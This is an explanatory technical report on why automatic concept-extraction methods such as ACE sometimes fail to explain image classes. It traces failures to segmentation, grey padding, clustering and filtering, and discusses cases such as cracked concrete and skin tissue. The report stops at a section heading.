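# When automatically extracted concepts fail to explain an image class

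## How concepts are extracted automatically and when they count as meaningful

Automatic concept-based explanation methods aim to identify what a trained image classifier relies on when it recognises a class of images. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first such method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE). ACE takes photographs of one class, cuts them into pieces and groups the pieces that produce similar numbers inside the classifier. It then presents each group to a person as a "concept", with a score for how much it matters to the prediction.

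The highest-scoring concepts for the class "police van" include the van's tyres and the police logo, which suggests that the classifier relies on both. ACE did much worse on cracked concrete. In *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) applied it to a classifier that tells cracked from sound concrete with 99.9% accuracy. Cracks are the only significant feature in those photographs, yet 80% of the concepts that ACE returned for "cracked" showed plain concrete.

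### Classifiers, activations and concepts

Both classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which consist of a series of layers. The first layer computes a set of numbers from the image's pixels, and each later layer computes its own set from the numbers of the layer before it. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The numbers a layer computes for an image are that layer's activations. They can be treated as coordinates, so that each image is a point in an "activation space" and the distance between any two images can be measured.

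The word "concept" has no settled definition. Ghorbani and colleagues concede that it is hard to define precisely. Posada-Moreno and colleagues define a concept as an abstract idea that a set of images represents and whose meaning those images share, so a meaningless group of patches would not count as one. By contrast, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as any function that gives each possible input a number between 0 and 1 for the degree to which the concept is present, whether or not a person could name it.

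The wider usage of "concept" suits the study of failures better, so here a concept is anything an extraction method returns as one thing the classifier responds to, either a set of image regions or a direction in activation space. Whether people find it meaningful has to be tested separately.

### Why researchers wanted to do without hand-labelled concepts

Earlier explanations were mostly saliency maps, which colour each pixel of a single picture by its importance to the prediction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how well people read such maps in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written into the image. Running the networks on pictures without captions showed whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people recruited online then used saliency maps to rate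 how important the picture and the caption were. Their answers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

Kim and colleagues proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in which the user names a concept, such as "striped", and supplies example pictures of it. TCAV then measures how sensitive a class is to that concept. It needs few examples. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

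TCAV tests only the concepts that a user proposes. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the number of possible concepts is unlimited, that each one needs hand-labelled examples, and that people may choose the wrong ones. For the class "basketball", the most important concept that ACE found was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images they checked contained a jersey. They report this as a correlation in the photographs that carried over into the network's predictions, but it also bears on the difficulty of choosing concepts. A user would presumably have started with the ball and might never have tested clothing. Kim and colleagues had already suggested identifying concepts automatically as future work, and two of them, Been Kim and James Wexler, later co-wrote the ACE paper.

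Before the ACE paper was published, a reviewer objected to a line in the submitted version claiming that ACE removes the need for human inspection. The reviewer thought this message was harmful, since segmentation can produce garbage and nobody can debug a model with bad concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues agreed in their reply that the aim was to assist experts, and promised to delete the line. NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, released both the review and the reply.

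### The ACE procedure

ACE uses a trained classifier to extract a class's concepts from a set of images of that class, called discovery images. Ghorbani and colleagues used Inception-V3, a widely used network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. They picked 100 of those classes at random and, for each, 50 random images from the training set. They stopped at 50 because TCAV works with 10 to 20 examples of a concept and 50 images yielded enough, "possibly because the concepts are frequently present in these images". One reviewer asked whether that depends on the dataset, but the paper reports extraction only on ImageNet.

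ACE first segments each image using SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring, similar pixels into patches. It runs SLIC three times per image, at resolutions of 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarsest segmentation should capture whole objects, and the finer ones should capture parts and textures. Neural networks that segment by meaning would give cleaner segments, but they need more computation, and most cannot segment the same image at several resolutions. Ghorbani and colleagues chose SLIC and accepted that some segments would be meaningless and others would contain several things.

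Segments have irregular outlines, but the classifier accepts only images of one standard size. ACE therefore enlarges each segment to that size, without preserving its proportions, and fills the area around it with a uniform grey of value 117.5, the zero point of Inception-V3's input scale. The network processes each padded segment as a separate image, and ACE records the activations at a layer named "mixed_8". Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers and chose this one as the best compromise between earlier layers, which are better at matching colours and textures, and later layers, which are better at matching objects. They caution that comparing segments this way works best with classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and proportion.

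ACE then groups similar segments. It treats two segments as similar if the straight-line distance between their activations is small, because earlier research found that such distances agreed well with human judgements of similarity. The K-means algorithm divides all segments of the class into 25 clusters, assigning each segment to the cluster with the nearest centre. Ghorbani and colleagues tried two other clustering algorithms and report that K-means gave the best results. From each cluster, ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre and discards the rest as outliers.

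Fifty images at 15 + 50 + 80 = 145 segments each produce 7,250 segments. ACE keeps at most 40 segments in each of 25 clusters, or 1,000 in total, so it discards at least 6,250 segments (86%) before anyone sees a concept. An average cluster starts with 290 segments, but the person who inspects it sees examples from only the 40 most typical, so a concept can look more coherent than the full cluster.

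ACE also drops whole clusters that are too rare. A cluster survives under any of three conditions:

- its segments come from more than half of the discovery images;
- they come from more than a quarter of the images, and the cluster has more segments than there are images (over 50);
- the cluster has more than twice as many segments as there are images (over 100).

The paper's appendix puts this screening after each cluster is cut to 40 segments, but a cluster of 40 can't meet a minimum of 50 or 100. Anyone rebuilding ACE from the paper should apply the size limits to the full clusters.

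The rules favour segments that recur across the photographs. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so asphalt segments form a solid cluster and are kept, while grass that appears in a single picture is discarded. This happens whether or not the classifier uses asphalt or grass to recognise a van, because the score for the class isn't used until the last step, when the TCAV score is computed.

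### The TCAV score

To score a concept, TCAV first turns it into a direction in activation space. It trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the concept's examples from those of random images. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept's side.

The next question is what happens to the class score when an image's activations move a little in that direction. Kim and colleagues call the answer the conceptual sensitivity. Without the subscripts that they attach for concept, class and layer, it reads:

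S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here x is an image of the class, and f(x) is its activations at the chosen layer. The function h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the class score. The vector v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1, and ε is the step size. The gradient ∇h(f(x)) lists how fast the class score changes as each activation changes. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

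Suppose a layer had only two activations and v were (0.6, 0.8). For an image whose gradient is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so a small step towards the concept raises the class score. For an image whose gradient is (1, −1), the sensitivity is −0.2, so the same step lowers the score.

The TCAV score of the concept is the share of images with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = |{x in X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|

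X is the set of images of the class, and the vertical bars count members. If a step towards the concept raises the class score for 40 of 50 images, the TCAV score is 40/50 = 0.8. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S(x), so forty barely perceptible rises and ten steep falls also give 0.8. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that includes the size of the effect. A concept with a low TCAV score can still influence the class score. At 0.1, a step towards the concept fails to raise the class score for nine images out of ten, and lowers it for most of those.

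Kim and colleagues also warn that any set of images yields a vector, even one picked at random, which matters a good deal for automatic extraction. They therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random images, and test whether the resulting scores differ significantly from 0.5, the value they take to indicate no relation to the class. Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) recommend more than 20 sets of random images for the same purpose in *ACE*, the code for their method.

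The caption experiment supports the TCAV score itself. Networks that classified cabs relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, the reliance varied across networks, and the score varied with it. But the experimenters had chosen those concepts themselves and knew what the examples showed. ACE gives TCAV groups of segments that nobody has looked at, so good results with chosen concepts don't guarantee good results with these groups.

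Later methods mostly factorise the activations instead of clustering segments. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) wrote the table of activations as a product of two smaller tables, one of which holds the concepts as directions. Kůr and colleagues (2026) describe automatic discovery in general as an encoder that extracts concepts from the activations and a decoder that rebuilds the activations from them.

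### Three requirements, and an objection

Ghorbani and colleagues list three properties that concepts should have for people to understand explanations made of them. They do not define "concept" itself.

1. Meaningfulness: each example means something on its own, and different people associate similar meanings with it. A single pixel usually fails here, while a patch that shows a texture or a part of an object can pass.
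2. Coherency: the examples of a concept look alike, and they look different from the examples of other concepts.
3. Importance: the presence of the concept is necessary for the correct prediction of images in the class.

Ghorbani and colleagues offer this list of properties as a starting point. ACE pursues the properties only indirectly. They write that to guarantee the first, a person would have to pick out the meaningful segments in the images, and to guarantee the second, a person would have to sort them too. ACE instead uses SLIC to segment the images and K-means to group the segments. The TCAV score measures something weaker than the third property, because the network's score for "zebra" may rise when an image becomes slightly more striped, even if the network would recognise the zebra without any stripes.

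The most critical of the three NeurIPS reviewers called the requirements "ill-defined, inconsistent, and overall vacuous". The reviewer argued that the meaningfulness requirement explains one undefined word with another. Coherency, in the reviewer's view, is a lower-level requirement that can conflict with meaningfulness, because "car", "person", "chair" and "phone" are meaningful concepts whose examples can look very different from one another. The reviewer also could not tell from the two requirements whether a zebra pattern would count as a high-level concept or only a texture. The summary of the reviews, which NeurIPS published separately, called the requirements "somewhat vague". Ghorbani and colleagues promised to clarify them and move them to the discussion at the end, but they still appear near the beginning of the published paper.

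The point about cars is serious, and Posada-Moreno and colleagues, who work on industrial inspection, make a similar one about scratches, which take many shapes but share one meaning. A method that groups segments by resemblance will tend to split such a concept into several or lose part of it among the outliers. Coherency therefore limits which concepts ACE can extract, and a class whose decisive feature varies a lot in appearance is harder for it to explain.

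Whether zebra stripes are a concept or a texture matters less. An explanation of the class "zebra" doesn't have to settle that question, but people who look at the examples do have to agree that they see stripes. Ghorbani and colleagues in effect measured this kind of agreement when they asked participants to describe a concept in one word and counted how many chose the same word. This makes meaningfulness measurable, even if the term itself remains loosely defined.

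### Failed concepts and failing classes

The rest of this report uses the first two requirements in this measurable form. A concept is meaningful if people recognise something in each of its examples and largely agree on what it is. It is coherent if its examples resemble one another and differ from the examples of other concepts. A *failed concept* is an extracted concept that is not meaningful, not coherent, or an artefact of the extraction, such as a set of examples grouped because of their grey padding. A duplicate also counts as failed, even if it is easy to name, because its examples do not differ from those of the concept it duplicates.

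This definition deliberately leaves out importance. Asphalt is a good concept for the police van, even though Ghorbani and colleagues found that it does not matter to the prediction. That finding is still useful information about the classifier. Faithfulness, meaning that a concept reflects what the classifier computes, is also separate from meaningfulness. A network may respond to a pattern for which people have no word. A group of segments that captures this pattern is faithful, but it fails as a concept because people cannot do anything with it.

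A class can fail even when most of its concepts have not, as the concrete shows. A patch of plain concrete is recognisable, and a group of such patches is coherent, so most of those concepts have not failed by the definition above. But in one of the runs, the top-ranked concepts contained no cracks. The crack is the telling feature of its class, the visible property that separates it from the others. A *failing class* is therefore a class whose extracted concepts are mostly failed, or omit a telling feature that the classifier uses. A feature counts as omitted if it is absent from the concepts shown to the user, which are the top four in the figures of the ACE paper, even if it appears in a lower-ranked cluster.

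The last part of the definition, "that the classifier uses", is the hardest to establish. For the concrete images, we can fairly safely infer that the classifier uses the only feature that separates the two classes, because it could hardly reach 99.9% accuracy otherwise. The inference is harder for basketball. An explanation that ranks jerseys first looks wrong to anyone who expects the ball, but if the network relies on jerseys, the explanation is correct and the network has learned the wrong feature.

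## What failed concepts look like and which extraction step produces them

In an appendix on ACE's drawbacks, Ghorbani and colleagues name three sources of meaningless or incoherent concepts: segmentation errors, clustering errors, and a similarity measure that matches things people find different. They call incoherent concepts rare and report that none ranked among the five most important for any of their 100 classes. ACE can also return several concepts that look like duplicates. The appendix does not explain how to tell which step produced a given bad concept, which anyone trying to repair an explanation needs to know.

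In *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) applied ACE to small convolutional networks that classify microscope images of skin tissue. The networks were trained to tell cancerous from non-cancerous tissue, or one type of skin cancer from another. In most of the experiments, the researchers planted a bias in the training images to see whether ACE would reveal it. They also found several technical faults and traced them to particular steps of the extraction.

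The table lists the symptoms in the order of the steps that cause them.

| What the examples show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Scraps that nobody can name, or several things in one segment | Segmentation | Other segment sizes; masking regions that the classifier ignores |
| Similar outlines around unrelated contents | Grey padding | Training the classifier with random grey patches |
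| Unrelated contents from the same part of the picture | Activations that depend on position | A fully connected layer |
| Several unrelated things in one cluster | Too few clusters, or mislabelled images | More clusters; checking the labels |
| The same thing in several clusters | Too many clusters, or a distinction that the network makes | Fewer clusters, or merging by hand |
| No trace of a feature that the classifier should need | The cluster filter, or the removal of outliers | Looking through what ACE discarded |

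### Segments that show nothing, or several things

SLIC groups pixels by similarity, so a segment boundary can cut through an object or enclose parts of two objects that look alike. This produces fragments that nobody can name and segments that contain, say, a tyre and the road beneath it. ACE then has to put the whole segment in one cluster, so some road ends up in the tyre cluster or some tyre in the road cluster. *CRAFT*, a paper on a later extraction method, lists this restriction to one cluster among ACE's limitations.

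Segment size also matters. Sauter and colleagues worked with tiles of 256 × 256 pixels. Cutting such a tile into 15 segments gives pieces of about 4,400 pixels each, the area of a square 66 pixels across. Cutting it into 80 gives pieces of about 800 pixels, the area of a square 29 pixels across. Sauter and colleagues found it difficult to make a diagnosis from patches this small.

*FACE* (2025), which introduces a newer extraction method, attributes part of ACE's weakness to the fragments and artificial edges that segmentation creates. Its tests inserted or deleted concepts and measured the effect on a ResNet-34 network's predictions, using 10,000 ImageNet images. ACE scored substantially lower than three factorisation methods. Because the methods also differ in other ways, the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from segmentation.

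Users can check the segmentation by outlining each segment in its original photograph. If people recognise a segment at once in context, the crop is too tight, and showing users the surroundings may be enough. If the outlines cut across objects, the segmentation is at fault. Sorting a cluster's segments by resolution also helps, because the scraps may all come from the finest of ACE's three passes, which the user can then drop for that class. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest tuning the segmentation for each class, since a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city street.

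A more drastic remedy is to remove irrelevant regions before segmentation. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, describes an extension of ACE called Visual Reasoning eXplanation that masks the parts of an image that contributed little to the output. This should remove many background segments, but any error in estimating which parts contributed will affect the extracted concepts. Masking also hides from the user what the classifier ignores, such as the asphalt under a police van.

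### Clusters that share an outline

Because of the grey padding, the network processes each segment together with a silhouette that no training image contained.

Sauter and colleagues found that this padding misled their networks. When they used a grey value of 117.5, as in the ACE paper, the extracted concepts seemed random or meaningless. They applied Guided Grad-CAM, a saliency method, to the padded segments of one concept, and it highlighted the outlines that SLIC had drawn rather than any biological property of the tissue. The networks used the outline to separate the classes, apparently because its shape resembled something specific to cancer.

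The grey areas also interfered with the classification, because the training images contained nothing like them. ACE returned TCAV scores in favour of the wrong class, and someone relying on them could have concluded that a pattern typical of healthy tissue counts as evidence of cancer.

The random images that TCAV compares with a concept's examples may add to the problem. In the instructions published with their code, Ghorbani and colleagues tell users to choose ordinary images from the dataset. If the examples have grey surroundings and the comparison images do not, the resulting direction may partly represent the grey.

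Sauter and colleagues fixed the problem with random cutout, which covers random parts of the training images with a plain colour, in this case a grey value of 127. The networks became insensitive to grey areas, and both the outline concepts and the misdirected scores disappeared. Cutout is also known to reduce overfitting, so it may improve the classifier.

They acknowledge that this remedy only suits models already trained with cutout, and they leave other models to future work. If an existing classifier is retrained with cutout, the new explanation describes the retrained classifier, not the original. The evidence also comes from inspecting results for one small architecture, without counting concepts before and after. Ghorbani and colleagues do not report the fault for Inception-V3, which has 1,000 classes. A two-class network may be more vulnerable, since an unfamiliar silhouette can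 only push it towards one class or the other.

Two checks need no retraining. One is to change the padding, for example to another colour, and cluster the segments again. If the clusters change a lot, they depended on the padding. The other is to fill each segment with a uniform colour and keep its outline. If these silhouettes still fall into the same cluster as the originals, the cluster depends on the outline.

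### Clusters that share a position

ACE enlarges the segments, but Sauter and colleagues did not, because cell size is probably an important feature in tissue images. When they then used activations from convolutional layers, ACE grouped the segments by location and the concepts were meaningless.

A convolutional layer applies the same detectors at every position in the image and keeps a separate number for each position. Suppose a layer had one detector, for stripes, and four positions. A strongly striped segment in the top left corner might produce the activations (1, 0, 0, 0), and an identical segment in the bottom right corner (0, 0, 0, 1). A barely striped segment in the top left might produce (0.4, 0, 0, 0). The straight-line distance between the two identical segments is about 1.41, while the distance between the two top-left segments is 0.6. K-means would therefore tend to group the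 two top-left segments, even though the two strongly striped segments look the same.

Sauter and colleagues switched to the fully connected layers near the end of the network, which combine information from all positions, and noticed no drawback. They add that another group had used such layers successfully on images of infected corneas. Averaging each detector's output over all positions would also remove the effect in the example above, since the identical segments would each score 0.25 and the barely striped one 0.1. A later layer may work less well for classes that depend on texture or colour.

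Ghorbani and colleagues used a convolutional layer without reporting this problem. The difference is probably that ACE enlarges every segment to fill the input, wherever the segment came from. This also removes size differences. In one example, ACE recognised two car windows as the same concept although one was twice as big. Ignoring size is useful for cars, but it would hide the fact that a cell nucleus is enlarged.

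One way to check for this fault is to record where each segment lay in its photograph and plot the positions for each cluster. A tight group of positions suggests a fault only when the segments' contents have nothing in common, since some concepts, such as sky, really do appear in the same place in most photographs.

### Mixed clusters and duplicates

K-means returns as many clusters as the user asks for, whether or not the class contains that many distinct things. Sauter and colleagues found a suitable number by trial and error, reducing it when they saw duplicate concepts and increasing it when they saw mixed, inconsistent ones.

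Ghorbani and colleagues used 25 clusters per class, while *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), an interactive tool for exploring ACE's output, defaults to 10. Both used 50 images per class and the same three segment resolutions, so the average cluster holds 290 segments with 25 clusters and 725 with 10. Choosing the number automatically does not obviously work better. Ghorbani and colleagues tried this with Affinity Propagation, which typically produced 30 to 70 clusters that they then had to merge.

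*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) derived the number of concepts for each class from the average number of segments that SAM, an image segmentation network, found in that class's images. But the number of separate things in an image need not match the number of distinctions the classifier makes.

Changing the number of clusters can't always fix both mixed clusters and duplicates. K-means groups segments to keep their squared distances from the cluster centres small, so it may split a large, varied group such as ocean into several clusters while leaving two small, unrelated groups together. Posada-Moreno and colleagues say that background and outliers also disturb ACE's clustering. In one comparison, they report that ACE's best configuration produced about ten concepts with more than three examples each, only half of which were meaningful. When a class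 has both mixed clusters and duplicates, it is usually easier to ask for more clusters and merge the duplicates by hand, because merging only requires looking at the examples, while separating a mixed cluster requires running the clustering again.

It is worth checking whether the network distinguishes between similar concepts before merging them. In their appendix on drawbacks, Ghorbani and colleagues show that ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as separate concepts with similarly high TCAV scores. They leave open whether the network represents the three differently or whether ACE should combine them into one "ocean" concept.

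A good way to test the split between wavy and calm water is to repeat the extraction with 50 other images of the class and new starting centres. If the two separate again, the split isn't an accident of the sample. Training a linear classifier to tell their activations apart can't show whether the split is arbitrary if it uses the same segments and layer. K-means assigns each segment to the nearest centre, so a flat boundary halfway between two centres always separates their clusters.

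Even a stable split may not matter for the prediction. One can test this by shifting an image's activations from the centre of one cluster towards the centre of the other and measuring how much the class score changes. If the score hardly changes, merging the two concepts removes nothing the user needs to understand that class. If it changes a lot, the network relies on a difference between the clusters, and the user needs help seeing it, such as captions or side-by-side examples.

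Some mixed clusters originate in the images. Huang and colleagues describe such a case for GoogleNet, an older ImageNet classifier, in a usage scenario with an invented user. The user looks at the class "tiger cat", a striped domestic cat, and finds that many of its concepts seem to be patches with no common theme. GoogleNet had classified 11 images labeled "tiger cat" as tigers, and on inspection all 11 appeared to show tigers. The concept with the most negative influence on "tiger cat" was a pattern of tiger stripes.

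The labels were clearly wrong, but it is less clear whether they caused the incomprehensible concepts. ACE ran with only 10 clusters here, which could also produce mixed groups. Repeating the extraction without the tigers, and then with more clusters, would help show whether the labels or the number of clusters was responsible. Either way, looking through the discovery images takes little time and should come before any change to the method's settings.

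### Features that the filter removes

A missing concept is harder to notice than a bad one because it doesn't appear in the output. One possible cause is that ACE discards rare clusters. With 50 discovery images, it keeps a cluster only if the cluster has segments from at least 26 images, more than 50 segments from at least 13 images, or more than 100 segments in total.

Suppose a feature appears in 10 of the 50 images and all 60 of its segments end up in one cluster. Ten images are too few for the first rule. The cluster has enough segments for the second rule, but again too few images, and the third rule requires at least 101 segments. ACE discards the cluster, no matter how coherent it is or how much the classifier relies on it in those 10 images.

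How common a feature must be depends on how many segments it fills in each image:

| Segments per image that shows the feature | Fewest images in which it must appear, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 26 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 4 to 8 | 13 |
| 10 | 11 |

A small feature that fills one segment at each of ACE's three resolutions has to appear in 17 images, about a third of the class, to survive. The feature in the example fills six segments per image and would have survived if it had appeared in 13 images.

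These figures apply only if K-means puts all of a feature's segments in one cluster. A feature with 80 segments from 24 images passes the second rule. If K-means splits it into two clusters of 40, neither passes any rule, and the feature disappears. Raising the number of clusters to separate mixed concepts can therefore remove an existing concept.

Adding more images of the same kind doesn't help, because the limits rise with the number of images. With 100 discovery images, the feature from the example would appear in about 20 of them, with about 120 segments. The rules would require more than 50 images, or more than 25 images with more than 100 segments, or more than 200 segments, so ACE would still discard it. Running ACE separately on the images that show the feature does help. If all 10 images contain it, the feature easily meets the first rule.

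The filter removes incidental features, such as the grass in a single photograph of a police van. But because it ignores the prediction, it also removes rare features that decide the class of the images they appear in.

The order of the steps also matters. If ACE cuts each cluster to 40 segments before applying the rules, as in the paper's appendix, only the first rule can still be met, and ACE discards a cluster of 300 segments from 24 images. The 40 segments nearest the centre may also come from fewer images than the full cluster, which makes the first rule harder to meet.

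The instructions for the code that Ghorbani and colleagues released do not specify whether the limits apply before or after clusters are cut to 40 segments. Their example command sets a value called "min_imgs" to 30 without explaining it. Indirect evidence suggests that the limits are meant for full clusters. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* keeps clusters of more than 50 segments and cites the ACE paper for the rule, but no cluster could meet that rule after being cut to 40. Because neither the ACE paper nor the instructions settle the order, anyone who reports results from ACE should check the clustering routine they ran and state which order it uses.

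A feature can also be lost from a cluster that ACE keeps. If a cluster of 290 segments contains 250 patches of plain concrete and 40 with cracks, its centre lies near the plain concrete, and the 40 segments that ACE keeps from the cluster may show no cracks. *CRAFT* raises concern about the information lost by removing outliers this way.

One way to trace a missing feature is to save all clusters before trimming or filtering, cut out a dozen examples of the feature by hand, pad them as ACE does and find the cluster whose centre is nearest to each. If most of the examples fall into a cluster that the filter discarded, the filter's limits are too strict for this class. If they fall into a surviving cluster but far from its centre, the trimming removed them, and more clusters may help. If they scatter over many clusters, the segmentation or the layer is the more likely cause. The same examples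 can serve as a concept for TCAV, which gives some indication of whether the class score responds to the feature.

### Surprising concepts that expose a bias

A concept can look wrong even when the extraction worked. The jerseys that ACE ranked first for "basketball", for example, resemble one another and people can easily name them, so the concept is coherent and meaningful.

There is also evidence that the network relies on jerseys to recognize basketball. Ghorbani and colleagues placed examples of each class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image and ran the result through Inception-V3. Patches of basketball jersey seemed to be enough for the network to predict "basketball". The explanation therefore correctly identifies a reliance on jerseys, which the network learned from photographs that almost always include them.

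The experiments by Sauter and colleagues allow a stricter test, because they knew in advance what the network could have learned. They drew a small red square in the upper left corner of every tile that showed a tumour, and only those, then trained a network to tell the two kinds of tile apart. Its perfect accuracy gave no hint that anything was wrong. ACE returned four significant concepts for cancerous tissue, each with a TCAV score of 1.0. In one of them, every example showed the red square, which a pathologist would immediately see isn't tissue. Guided Grad-CAM also highlighted the square, along with cells across the rest of the tile that a user could mistake for part of the reason for the network's prediction.

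The red square and the grey silhouette are easy to confuse because both are artificial features that make segments cluster together. The square is in the original tiles, where the classifier can use it for every prediction, while the silhouette appears only after ACE cuts out a segment. The first check on an odd concept is therefore whether it appears in the unprocessed images. If it does, the next check is whether adding it to images of another class, or removing it from images of this one, changes the prediction. If the prediction changes, the concept has exposed a bias that needs to be fixed in the training data.

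Some biases are much harder to see. In another experiment, Sauter and colleagues trained a network to separate melanoma from other skin cancers, using melanoma images from one collection and the rest from another, without correcting for differences in staining and scanning. The network again reached 100% accuracy, and ACE returned one significant concept. The concept's examples had no cell shape or texture in common, and Sauter and colleagues concede that the bias might be hard to recognise at first. Such a concept has failed by the definition used here because people can't say what it shows, yet it appears to be faithful.

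To confirm the bias, they listed where the examples came from, and all of them came from the same collection. This is weak evidence because each class came from a single collection, so any concept specific to one class would have given the same result. A companion experiment on the same task provides better evidence. In it, they evened out the colours of the two collections and varied them at random during training, and ACE then returned two concepts that showed cell nuclei and the tissue around them. This difference suggests that the unrecognisable concept did reflect staining and scanning. Before dismissing a concept as noise, it is therefore sensible to compare its examples by hospital, scanner or other source, preferably within a single class.

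## Which image classes are most likely to yield uninformative concepts

ACE explained police vans well and cracked concrete badly. Part of the difference comes from the classes themselves, because images of some classes are harder to segment and cluster. A list of risky classes would help anyone deciding which explanations to check first, but most researchers report averages or a handful of examples rather than results for each class. The classes that do badly also often have several awkward properties at once. The best evidence concerns small features in industrial photographs.

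### Features that are small or depend on size

In 2023, Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared ACE with their own method, SPACE, which cuts images into equal squares and keeps them at their original scale. They trained three network architectures (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) with ten random seeds each on photographs of concrete, metal nuts and leather. From each network they extracted the concepts of one defect class, examined each concept's examples and labelled the concept "aligned" if it showed the defect. A recognisable patch of plain metal therefore counts as not aligned, even though it has not failed as a concept.

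The table shows results for ACE with its usual three segment resolutions. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest average among the three architectures.

| Class | Images in the class | Concepts per run | Share of concepts that showed the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked concrete | 20,000 | 13 to 15 | 45–83% |
| Metal nuts with a coloured mark | 22 | 10 to 11 | 23–37% |
| Leather with a red mark | 19 | 9 to 10 | 9–11% |

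Posada-Moreno and colleagues were promoting a rival to ACE, and they do not report hiding each concept's source method from the person labelling it. The labels are probably still reliable, because cracks are easy to see and the metal-nut dataset comes with masks that mark each defect. They also altered ACE slightly, taking activations from the last layer before the output and compressing them to 30 dimensions before clustering.

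The table's figures come from the paper's appendix, which lists every configuration separately. They are safer to use than the main text's claim that about half of the metal nut concepts were meaningful.

The often-repeated finding that 80% of ACE's concepts for cracked concrete showed plain concrete comes from only three example runs, apparently on a single VGG-16 network. Over all ten VGG-16 networks, however, 83% of the concepts ACE found with its usual resolutions showed cracks. The example runs used one resolution each. They also smoothed the images more before segmentation and made SLIC favour compact segments over segments that follow the colours. Both changes could make a thin crack harder to isolate, though Posada-Moreno and colleagues did not test them separately.

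ACE can explain cracked concrete with some settings and not with others. Cutting the images into 200 pieces worked worst. Only 14% to 23% of the resulting concepts showed cracks, because most small pieces of a cracked wall contain no crack. But when the share was high, as with the VGG-16 networks, ACE returned about 12 crack concepts for each network, and many were probably duplicates.

The metal nuts show how erratic extraction can be when the feature is small. Posada-Moreno and colleagues analysed the "color" class, which consists of nuts with a red, blue or black mark. In one set of example runs, ACE found red marks when it cut each image into 15 or 200 segments, but with 50 segments, none of the concepts it returned contained a mark. Someone who had only that run would have seen several groups of plain metal and no sign that another setting would have revealed the marks.

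The averages show that this run was not unusual. With 15 segments, ACE returned an average of 0.1 aligned concepts for DenseNet-121, or one in every ten runs. No single resolution brought the share of aligned concepts above 20% for any architecture. Combining the three usual resolutions did better, which is a reason to keep all three when the size of the distinguishing feature is unknown.

Leather was harder still, and ACE found only about one concept per run that showed the red mark, even with the three resolutions combined. With 200 segments, it found none in any run on ResNet-18 or VGG-16. SPACE often failed too. On ResNet-18, between 13% and 45% of its concepts showed the mark, depending on the size of the squares. Posada-Moreno and colleagues suggest that when ACE enlarges small segments, their outlines become more prominent and it groups them by outline, a problem similar to the padding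 fault in the skin-tissue networks.

Nearly all the networks classified the nuts and the leather almost perfectly, which would normally suggest that they had learned to use the marks. However, one network's recall for the marked nuts (the share it recognised) was 0.955, or 21 out of 22. Only 22 such images exist in total, so the test apparently included training images. With so few pictures, a network could also score well by memorising other details. Perfect accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the networks used the marks here than it was for the concrete.

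#### A worked example: pinholes in metal castings

Posada-Moreno and colleagues also analysed 280 photographs of a cast metal part, half of them showing defects. The most common defect was the pinhole, a small pore in the metal. None of ACE's concepts showed pinholes specifically.

The size of the pinholes is not given, so suppose that one covers 0.1% of the image. In a 900 × 900 pixel photograph, it would be about 28 pixels across. The next table shows what happens to this pinhole at different resolutions if all segments are squares of equal size.

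| Segments per image | Share of the image in one segment | Share of that segment filled by the pinhole | Enlargement of the segment's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.7% | 1.5% | 3.9 times |
| 50 | 2% | 5% | 7.1 times |
| 80 | 1.25% | 8% | 8.9 times |
| 200 | 0.5% | 20% | 14.1 times |

Even at the finest resolution ACE normally uses, 92% of the segment containing the pinhole is ordinary metal. Its activations will probably resemble those of the plain segments around it, so K-means will tend to put them all in one cluster. Using more segments makes the pinhole more prominent but also enlarges it more, so the hole in the network's input is far larger than any in its training data. Posada-Moreno and colleagues also attribute ACE's failure to large segments being too unspecific and small ones needing too much enlargement.

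Enlarging segments also hides differences in size, and in quality control, size can distinguish a defective hole from a harmless pore. A hole 20 pixels wide in one of the coarsest segments and a pore 9 pixels wide in one of the finest both end up about 80 pixels wide, so ACE may present them as one concept.

The castings also show why a missing feature is hard to interpret. ACE's concepts included a yellow line along one edge of the part, which suggested that the network relied on that line alone. SPACE also returned the yellow line, along with pinholes and letters from the back of the part. A specialist explained that the defective parts had come from a different mould, with slightly different shapes and letters. The network could therefore have reached its 100% accuracy without using pinholes.

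SPACE gave high importance to its pinhole concepts, which suggests that the classifier did use the pinholes. A more direct test would be to retouch the pinholes out of some of the photographs and run the network again. If the class score fell, ACE would have missed an informative feature that the classifier uses. If the score stayed the same, ACE's account would be more accurate than it seemed.

### Classes defined by an absence

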